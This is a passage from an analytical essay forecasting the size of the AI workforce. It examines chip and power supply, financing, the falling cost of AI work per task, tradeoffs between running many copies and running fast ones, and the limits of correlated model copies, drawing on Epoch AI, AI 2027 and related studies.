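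The product also leaves out the extra computing that larger models need to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the computing needed per token grows about 2.1-fold. If the computing available for inference grew 2.5-fold a year, developers could run only about 1.2 times as many copies each year. GPT-5's modest running cost suggests that developers have avoided most of this increase so far. But they did so partly with better algorithms, which the 25-fold figure already includes as improvements in ability. That figure is more useful as a rough index of AI progress than as a forecast of the number of workers.

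### How long a 500-fold increase would take

About 3.5 billion people have jobs worldwide, 500 times Epoch AI's figure of 7 million. Growing 500-fold takes log(500) / log(g) years, where g is the factor by which the number multiplies each year.

| Annual growth | What grows at that rate | Years from 7 million to 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | The world's AI computing (Dean) | 7.7 |
| 4 times | Copies of a fixed model that a constant budget can run (Genewein and colleagues) | 4.5 |
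| 10 times | Effective compute (Genewein and colleagues) | 2.7 |
| 25 times | Effective training compute multiplied by inference compute (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 1.9 |

Counting from October 2025, the AI workforce would match the human one in mid-2033 at the lowest growth rate and in autumn 2027 at the highest. The date also depends on the starting figure. Epoch AI's interval for it ran from 400,000 to around 300 million workers. If the AI workforce grew 10 times larger each year, it would match the human one in 3.9 years from the bottom of that interval and 1.1 years from the top. At 2.25 times a year, it would take 11 years from the bottom and 3 from the top.

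The 7 million count as workers only on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Multiplying by 500 gives 3.5 billion workers with the same limits, and most employers could not find enough of those tasks for them. The table therefore shows how quickly capacity could grow, but it does not estimate how quickly the models will learn to do whole jobs.

### The chip forecast against the chips sold

Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. The first figure was close to Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if it takes six.

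Sales figures suggest that the 2026 projection is also about right, and perhaps low. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If that pace held through December, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million and the total would reach 53 million, with around 42 million running. The total for 2027 would then pass 100 million even if sales grew by only half. These are extrapolations, and the two sources convert chips into H100-equivalents slightly differently. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database also have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction, so the difference between 40 million and 53 million is not firm evidence that the forecast was too low.

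Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly additions were rising about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. Shipments of Google's chips have not slowed in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

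### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip begins as a pattern etched on a silicon wafer. A factory then joins the chip to stacks of fast memory through very dense connections, a step called advanced packaging. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production until the end of 2027, and wafers to limit it after that.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, multiplied its packaging capacity by about 2.5 in 2024 and planned to multiply it by 1.6 each year through 2026. Dean thought it would beat its plan and double capacity each year. But newer chips are harder to package, and more of them fail, so he divided that factor of 2 by 1.2 to get his yearly growth factor of about 1.65.

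He made the same calculation for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, which supplies about 60% of it, expected demand to grow 1.6-fold a year. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and taller stacks are harder to make. A shortage would limit running AI workers more than training them, because generating text depends more on fast memory.

Wafers were plentiful when Dean wrote. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and would use no more than about 40% in 2027 even if their output doubled every year. After that, they would have to compete with phone and computer chips for the remaining capacity or wait for new factories, which take years to build. Dean expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. With chips still improving 1.35 times a year, computing power would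 then grow about 1.7 times a year. At that rate, the 500-fold increase that takes 7.7 years in the table would take more than ten.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents may understate how quickly the capacity to run agents is growing, because it rates them only by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI has built an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI reports that, by this index, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If the factor of 3 from algorithms also applied, agent capacity would grow about 14 times a year, faster than Genewein and colleagues' estimate. But one year is too short to establish a trend, and any gain from making up for neglected memory can't be repeated.

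### Power and sites

Dean expected AI data centres to need 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 62 at the end of 2027, with about 50 of the 62 in the United States, or around 3.5% of American generating capacity. He assumed that the power needed per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment, would fall from 0.75 kilowatts in 2025 to 0.55 in 2027 as chips continued to become more efficient.

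OpenAI's figures suggest that he was optimistic about 2025. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year, or 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent that Epoch AI estimates it was using. At that rate, the 100 million H100-equivalents he projected for 2027 would draw about 110 gigawatts. The real figure should be lower because newer chips do more per watt, but power could still become scarce sooner than the forecast implies. American utilities would face most of the strain because 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI.

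A developer needs a large grid connection at a particular site, along with permits and a building crew, so national electricity totals are a poor guide to how quickly it can get power. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic is using five sites from several developers, each with 168 to 430 megawatts, for a total of 1.43 gigawatts. The developers already had land and power and could build in parallel, so Anthropic did not have to wait for one company to prepare every site.

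A large training run benefits from having its chips close together, which is one reason companies compete to build the biggest site. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. AI workers with separate jobs can run in separate buildings, so a limit on the size of one site would slow the training of new models more than it would reduce the number of workers.

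### Who pays for the chips

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital investment in 2026. Some of that pays for maintenance, leases and power contracts for later years, so not all of it buys chips right away. Even so, the industry was buying less computing than its customers wanted. Dean had projected $600 billion for all AI data centres in 2026, so companies are spending more than AI 2027 forecast.

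In June, Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance expansion. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. About $35 billion of that debt pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom guarantees most of the chip debt, and Google provides similar support for the data centres. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the guaranteed chip debt but asked for 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which would also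 be repaid last if Anthropic stopped paying.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but the loan guarantees come from Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic buys more chips. If demand for AI fell sharply, both companies would lose sales just as lenders called on them to pay, and similar loans would become much harder to get.

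A developer may also choose to borrow less than lenders would provide. In his interview with Patel, Amodei argued that a company has to commit to buying computing power before it knows its revenue, and that it can go bankrupt if the growth it planned for comes a year late. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue expects ten times as much next year and commits to $80 billion of computing. If revenue grows only fivefold, the company takes in $50 billion and owes $80 billion.

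Buying too little computing can also be expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and it agreed to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year. But owing more than it earns is more likely to bankrupt a company than overpaying for computing it needs. So Amodei's caution makes sense even for someone who shares his timetable, and it slows the growth of the AI workforce even where chips and power are available.

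Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing, they can grow only as fast as the total, however much they can borrow. Epoch AI calculates that for their computing to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The world could afford that only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

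### How much of the world's computing goes to AI workers

The leading developers have not reached that point. The five that Epoch AI tracks used 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running in December 2025, or about half if only 12 million were running. The rest served smaller developers, image and video generators, scientific models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. The leading developers can expand by taking over some of this capacity, though there are few companies to rent it from. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

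OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total and kept growing at those rates, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. A company's AI workforce can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for several years. But a company with 11% of the world's computing, as OpenAI had, can gain at most another factor of nine by increasing its share.

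It may not use much of that computing to run workers, either. Dean imagined a leading company at the end of 2027 with 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents and about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The copies do the company's research and need only 6% of its computing, because Dean assumed large gains in algorithms and chips specialised for inference. The company uses 35% for experiments the copies design and 20% to generate training data. It could run many more copies if it gave them more computing, but they would have less to test their ideas with.

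Outside the developers' own research, AI workers compete with paying customers for computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. Supply is growing only three- to fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The demand estimate is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. But rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May, as they would in a shortage.

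Growth of 3 to 4 times a year is probably the best guide to the next few years, because it tracks the number of tokens that chips can actually serve. At that rate, 7 million workers would become 3.5 billion in 4.5 to 5.7 years, provided that a day's work kept using the same number of tokens. Research by AI systems could raise the rate.

### Counting digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a forecast from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, starts from what people might want AI for. Shiller expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but he warns that a 95% confidence interval would cover several orders of magnitude.

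By "digital mind" he means an AI system that looks like a candidate for moral concern, whether or not it has any experiences. He lists five traits:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in a complex environment
- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence

A system doesn't need all five traits. For some of his analysis, he scores each one from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the total, so a system that totals 10 counts as about twice as "minded" as one that totals 7.

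Shiller mainly counts relationships and roles. If one model on one cluster of chips gives a hundred people a virtual friend each, he counts a hundred minds. He made one estimate by predicting how many people and businesses would adopt such systems for each purpose, and another from the likely supply of chips. In his median case, most digital minds are companions, personal secretaries and characters in games. Replacements for office workers add a great deal to the average across all his scenarios, because a few unlikely scenarios include enormous numbers of them.

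His figure of hundreds of millions of minds is therefore hard to compare with a forecast of AI labour. If 300 million people each talked to an AI companion for 20 minutes a day, he would count 300 million minds, but the conversations would add up to the daily working hours of only 12.5 million people. A programming agent that works without breaks but has no lasting goals or personality might barely qualify as a mind, yet do the work of several employees.

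The difference also helps explain why Shiller doesn't expect computing to be the main limit. He points out that chipmakers have met demand for half a century, and he thinks people's interest in humanlike AI and their comfort with it will matter more. The 2026 shortage makes that harder to accept for agents that work around the clock, but a companion that is idle most of the day needs very little computing.

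## Is an hour of AI work getting cheaper?

An AI worker runs only if someone will pay for it, so the size of the AI workforce depends on cost as well as the supply of chips. AI companies charge by the token, so the price of a finished task depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. To compare that price with a wage, forecasters divide it by the hours a skilled person would need for the task.

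These three prices can move in different directions. Suppose a developer halves its price per token, but its new model does bigger tasks and uses six times as many tokens on each. A task now costs three times as much. If the old tasks would take a person two hours and the new ones twelve, the price of AI work equivalent to an hour of human work has halved.

Token use has risen greatly with the move from chatbots to agents. Quartz (2026) reports that a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agents doing programming tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code.

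### Adding failures and checking

The cost of a successful piece of AI work is

cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ success rate + cost of human checking

The success rate matters because customers pay for failed attempts too. A model that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts per success. If a person checks every attempt, the cost of checking doubles as well.

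Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with a software engineer on a job that takes the engineer an hour, such as finding a bug in a program. The model uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens, while the engineer costs $50 to $100. This comparison assumes that the model succeeds and that nobody has to check its work.

The table adds both complications. It assumes that an engineer earns $75 an hour, that the model succeeds half the time, and that checking an attempt takes 15 minutes, or $18.75 of the engineer's time.

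| What the customer pays for | Cheapest case | Dearest case |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| One success, without checking | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| One success, with every attempt checked | $39.50 | $57.50 |
| One attempt and one check, with the engineer redoing failed jobs | $57.25 | $66.25 |

The AI still costs less than the engineer's $75, but the saving has shrunk from 87–99% to 12–47%. The last row is often more realistic, because trying again helps only if the model failed by bad luck. When a job is beyond the model's ability, a person has to do it.

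In the third row, making tokens ten times cheaper would cut the total by only 5% in the cheapest case and 31% in the most expensive. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would cut it by 44% in both cases. Checking will probably remain necessary for some time. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

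The comparison also uses an expensive worker, a software engineer. If the worker and the checker both earned $15 an hour, each success would cost between $9.50 and $27.50, so the AI might not save any money. Cheap tokens will therefore make AI competitive in well-paid work first, provided it can do that work.

### What agents cost in late 2026

Posted prices now vary widely. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises the AI work behind it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Epoch AI used the same output price for GPT-5 a year earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 and $1.20 after a July price cut (Willison, 2026).

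The output price alone isn't enough to estimate an agent's bill. Companies charge much less for the earlier work that an agent rereads at each step, known as cached input. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a 2026 study of programming agents, cached input made up at least 90% of the tokens, after rounding, and output made up about 3%. At the list prices of the model Kimi K3, cached input accounted for only 27% to 38% of the cost, and output accounted for at least half.

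The RE-Bench agents described earlier read about 29 million tokens per run and wrote about 499,000. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, such a run would cost about $11 if all the input were cached, at $0.20 per million tokens, and $63 if none of it were.

The choice of model makes a larger difference. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, the average run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, at list prices on 6 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra was therefore more than 150 times as expensive. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. Condensing an agent's memory also raised the cost, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

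Even so, the more expensive model can cost less per success. If each attempt needed an $18.75 check, an attempt would cost about $18.80 with GLM and $27.20 with Astra, including the check. If, for illustration, GLM succeeded 60% of the time and Astra 90%, each success would cost about $31 with GLM and $30 with Astra. This shows why customers keep paying for the strongest models when cheap ones cost almost nothing to run.

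### The falling price of a fixed ability

Most research on AI prices measures how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match leading models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores tracked, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with the fastest declines in the most recent year of data. But a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use.

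In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs, including all the tokens the models used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But running the newest models on the same tests became more expensive over that period, and about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was associated with higher spending.

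Among recent estimates that count tokens, the fastest fall in cost comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. They found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost fell by 47% a quarter from 2023, or about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004.

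The decline is steepest when an ability is new. On average, the cost of reaching a score fell by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of producing an answer may then be falling more slowly than its price.

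They also warn that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and that few customers switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the report's figures for the years before 2023 are extrapolations. The tests consist of short questions, so we can infer little from them about the price of a week's work.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores, and used a regression to separate the effect of ability on price from the effect of time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given ability fell by about 40% a year. With other reasonable measures of ability, the fall was between 29% and 59% a year. The prices of individual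 models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

| Study | What it priced | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from models that match a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score, counting all tokens | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A benchmark run at a given score, counting all tokens | 5- to 10-fold |
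| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's rate is so much lower partly because it gives every model on sale the same weight, including expensive ones that few people buy. Among 56 models with usage data from 2025, the decline was steeper when Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models. The rates also cover different periods. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which fits the shortage of computing power described earlier. But OpenAI cut Luna's price at the end of that period, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

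None of this shows that the average finished task is getting cheaper. Zhu tried to find out by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used per task, but withdrew the result given in the paper's first version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, so the series could not reflect any change in how many tokens a model used. One of the revised estimates is that the cost per task rose 36% a year, with an interval from a 46% fall to a fourfold rise. Zhu concludes that the data are not enough to tell whether the cost is rising or falling.

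For an employer who has a fixed task and can switch models, the most useful estimate is probably that the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year. This estimate accounts for the tokens that reasoning models use, and its lower end matches the pace Emberson and Roodman found for abilities two years old.

### Does each new ability cost more?

A forecaster who expects AI to do longer and harder jobs needs to know what those jobs will cost when a model can first do them. METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what each additional hour of this horizon costs. If task length and cost both triple, AI stays as competitive with people as it was. If cost rises faster than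 length, AI's first completions of the longest tasks only demonstrate what is possible, and employers have to wait until they can afford to use AI for them.

Ord calculated an hourly rate by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would take to do it. He took the costs from a METR chart that plots the length of task each model can complete against the amount spent on tokens. The line for a human engineer is nearly straight, because eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. Each model's line rises steeply at first and then flattens, until more spending barely increases the task length.

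The cheapest point on each line, which Ord calls the model's sweet spot, ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for the engineer. The models became much more expensive near the limit of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour where its line began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, its full time horizon. That is $525 per attempt, or $1,050 per success at a 50% success rate. The engineer would cost $180 for the same work.

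Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. He notes that the chart included few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so their true costs could be several times lower.

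In its February 2026 reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that a new ability can be expensive at first. But it points out that every model in his comparison was among the best available at its release, so his data could not show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. The work gets cheaper because developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, new chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and later models often need fewer tokens.

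On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. But GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI says the decline could slow, because very small models may never make good agents and models that imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable.

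The two also disagree about reinforcement learning. Ord argues that it improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which the customer pays for with every use. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but not the cost of running the model. He points to an OpenAI chart of scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computing power to run the model raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much to train it raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times as much computing power to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

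Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs explain much of the improvement, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The chart had only a few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. Better training methods can also produce larger gains from the same amount of computing. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, each increase in computing produced more than twice as much improvement with a newer method as with an older one.

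Epoch AI's reply shows that expensive abilities get cheaper, but it does not settle Ord's claim that each new ability starts out more expensive per hour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested that claim on successive frontier models and found no increase. At each model's 50% time horizon, the AI cost roughly 3% as much as a person, or less than $4 an hour using Ord's figure for an engineer's hourly cost. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labour than shorter ones. Even when Redwood limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

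Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains how total spending can rise without making AI less competitive. If an agent costs $5 to run on a task that takes a human one hour and $50 on a task that takes ten, it costs $5 per hour of human work in both cases. AI becomes less competitive only if it costs more to do the same amount of human work.

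Redwood's evidence is stronger on this point because it compares successive models directly, while Ord had to infer a trend from a few curves and uncertain prices. His warning is still useful for the hardest tasks a model can manage, where extra spending achieves little. The 3% figure covers METR's software tasks and excludes the cost of having a person check the results. If an engineer spends 15 minutes checking work that would take them an hour to do, the checking alone costs 25% as much as having the engineer do it.

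### From the price to the number of workers

The number of AI workers a company can afford is its budget divided by the yearly cost of one. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI research staff, and the first AI able to do the job costs $1,000 for each hour of human work it replaces. The company can buy 10 million hours a year, the output of 5,000 people who each work 2,000 hours. The table shows how many AI workers it could afford later if the budget and the AI's ability stay the same.

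| Yearly fall in cost | Workers at first | After one year | After two years | Years until an hour costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5,000 | 8,500 | 14,000 | 4.3 |
| 5-fold | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 1.0 |

At $1,000 an hour, the company would use the AI only where speed or secrecy was very valuable, or where it could not hire enough people. Once the price fell below an engineer's pay, many more employers would want it and total spending would rise. The workforce could then grow much faster than the table suggests, until the supply of chips limited it. So there might be only thousands of copies running when human-level AI first arrives, and millions a year or two later.

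A lower price doesn't always mean that the same chips can run more copies. A chip can do twice as many tasks if each needs half as much computing, but it does no more than before if the developer merely accepts a smaller profit. OpenAI's price cut for Luna may have involved both. According to Willison, the input price fell by 80%, while OpenAI said that improved software, much of it written by its GPT-5.6 Sol model, had cut serving costs by 20%. Other savings may explain some of the difference, but OpenAI's costs probably fell less than its price. The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is therefore a safer basis than the 13-fold fall in price for forecasting how many copies a fixed stock of chips can run.

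A shortage could also raise the price of the best models while older abilities continue to get cheaper. Epoch AI expects this if demand keeps outgrowing supply, with everyday users moving to smaller models. Most of the AI workforce would then be cheap models, and the most capable models would go to whoever could pay the most. The number of agents that can run at once depends heavily on which models they use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

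## Do a million copies do the work of a million people?

The estimates so far count a million copies working at human speed as a million workers. That is reasonable if they have a million separate jobs to do. On a shared project, some copies would have to wait for others and some would repeat work, as people do. Copies of one model are also more likely than people to make the same mistakes. But an operator has options that an employer lacks, such as running fewer copies at higher speed.

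### More copies or faster ones

AI 2027's compute forecast compares running many slow copies with running fewer fast ones on 1,000 chips of a type that Dean expected a leading developer to have in 2027. Each chip does arithmetic as fast as 100 H100s, has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second from it. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes. The 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

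The difference comes from memory. At each step, a chip has to read the model's parameters and each session's *cache*, the stored calculations on that session's earlier text. Dean assumed an average session of 20,000 tokens, which takes up about 25 gigabytes of cache.

To run the most copies, the operator puts the whole model on each chip and fills most of the remaining memory with caches, enough to run 440 sessions together (*batching*). The chip reads 16 terabytes at each step (5 of parameters, which all the sessions share, and 11 of caches), so it can take 45 steps a second.

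To run the fastest copies, the operator spreads the model over ten chips and gives them only ten sessions. Together the chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step needs only 5.3 terabytes, so they can run 1,350 steps a second. But because only ten sessions share each reading of the parameters, each token requires 530 gigabytes of reading instead of 36, and the total output of the 1,000 chips falls by a factor of about 15.

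The ten chips also have to exchange partial results for every token. Dean assumed they could do this without delay. If the operator spread the model over all 1,000 chips, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for one another's results.

| Arrangement of the 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on one chip, 440 sessions | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
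| Model on ten chips, 50 sessions | 5,000 | 1,150 | 5.8 million |
| Model on ten chips, 10 sessions | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle row applies Dean's assumptions to a less extreme choice. Going from there to the bottom row makes each copy 17% faster but cuts output by more than three-quarters, so few operators would want to go that far.

The top row is probably too high, because Dean's calculation accounts only for memory. A token from this model takes 20 trillion operations, so a chip generating 19,800 tokens a second would need to perform 4×10¹⁷ operations a second. That is about the chip's theoretical peak, even if it does four-bit arithmetic four times as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used to rate it. At 30% of peak, the top of Epoch AI's range for generating text, the 1,000 chips would produce about 6 million tokens a second. The fastest arrangement would then reduce output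 by a factor of 4 or 5, and the middle one would barely reduce it.

### AI 2027's workforce

Dean expected the leading company to choose something between the extremes for its AI researchers.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
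| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

The million copies at 50 times human speed described earlier come from the forecast's summary, which puts that speed at 500 words a second. But 430 tokens a second is only about 320 words, so the summary's workforce would write 2.6 times as much as the one in the table. The table is the better source because it shows the chips and model sizes behind its numbers.

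The first-quarter workforce would need its chips to run at 86% of their peak arithmetic speed. At 30%, there would be only about 100,000 copies. The fourth-quarter workforce would need 26%, because by then the model has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size. Dean expected it to shrink that quickly because, in the scenario, AI systems have taken over the research. The 600,000 copies therefore depend on AI research speeding up as much as AI 2027 describes.

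### Work that has to be done in order

Dean thought developers would start to favour speed over numbers in 2028, partly because extra copies would add less and less. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives one reason. If a share s of a project must be done in sequence and N equal workers can divide the rest perfectly, the project finishes sooner by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

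Suppose a project would take one worker 1,000 days, and a tenth of the work is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Ten workers need 190 days, 100 for the chain and 90 for the rest. A hundred workers need 109 days. A million workers still need slightly more than 100 days, so no number of workers can make the project more than ten times faster.

Faster workers also finish the sequential steps sooner. If a person thinks at ten tokens a second, Dean's 440,000 copies work at 4.5 times human speed and his 1,000 fast copies at 135 times. The larger group would finish this project in 22 days and the smaller one in about 18 hours, although the smaller group produces only a fifteenth as much text. The smaller group would finish any single project first if more than about one part in 31,000 of the work is sequential. The larger group would do better if it had hundreds of thousands of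 separate projects. Waiting for experiments would reduce the advantage of speed.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project, but an operator with more copies can try more approaches to a problem. That helps only if the copies try different things. If 1,000 copies each pick at random from 1,000 approaches, they will try only about 630, because some approaches will be picked more than once. Copies of one model will probably cover even fewer, since they tend to favour the same ideas. An operator can avoid this by assigning each copy a different approach, but someone has to list the approaches first.

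### Mistakes that copies share

An operator can also give many copies the same question and accept the most common answer. This works very well if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each copy had a 59% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority answer from 1,001 copies would almost always be right.

In practice, copies of a model have difficulty with the same questions. Suppose each copy has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 yes-or-no questions and a 5% chance on each of another 40. One copy gets 59 right on average. A majority vote among 1,001 copies gets 60, only one more, because the majority is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

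Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, describe this with an effective team size, the number of independent copies that would be equivalent to a correlated team:

effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the copies' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As N grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ. In the example ρ is about 0.8, so a million copies are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

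They tested 13 small open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies and found an average correlation of 0.78, close to the one in the example. Increasing a team from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of its vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Averaging the copies' rough numerical estimates also helped little, because about 87% of the squared error was common to all of a model's copies. Even an unlimited number of copies could remove only the other 13%.

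These results may understate what voting can do for current models. Most of the models tested had to give an answer before explaining it, while current systems reason first. The two that reasoned first gained 2.8 and 7.2 points when teams grew from one copy to 30. Those gains are small for 30 times the computing.

Discussion helps more than voting. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 34% to 62%, but discussion with one other copy helped as much as discussion with 29.

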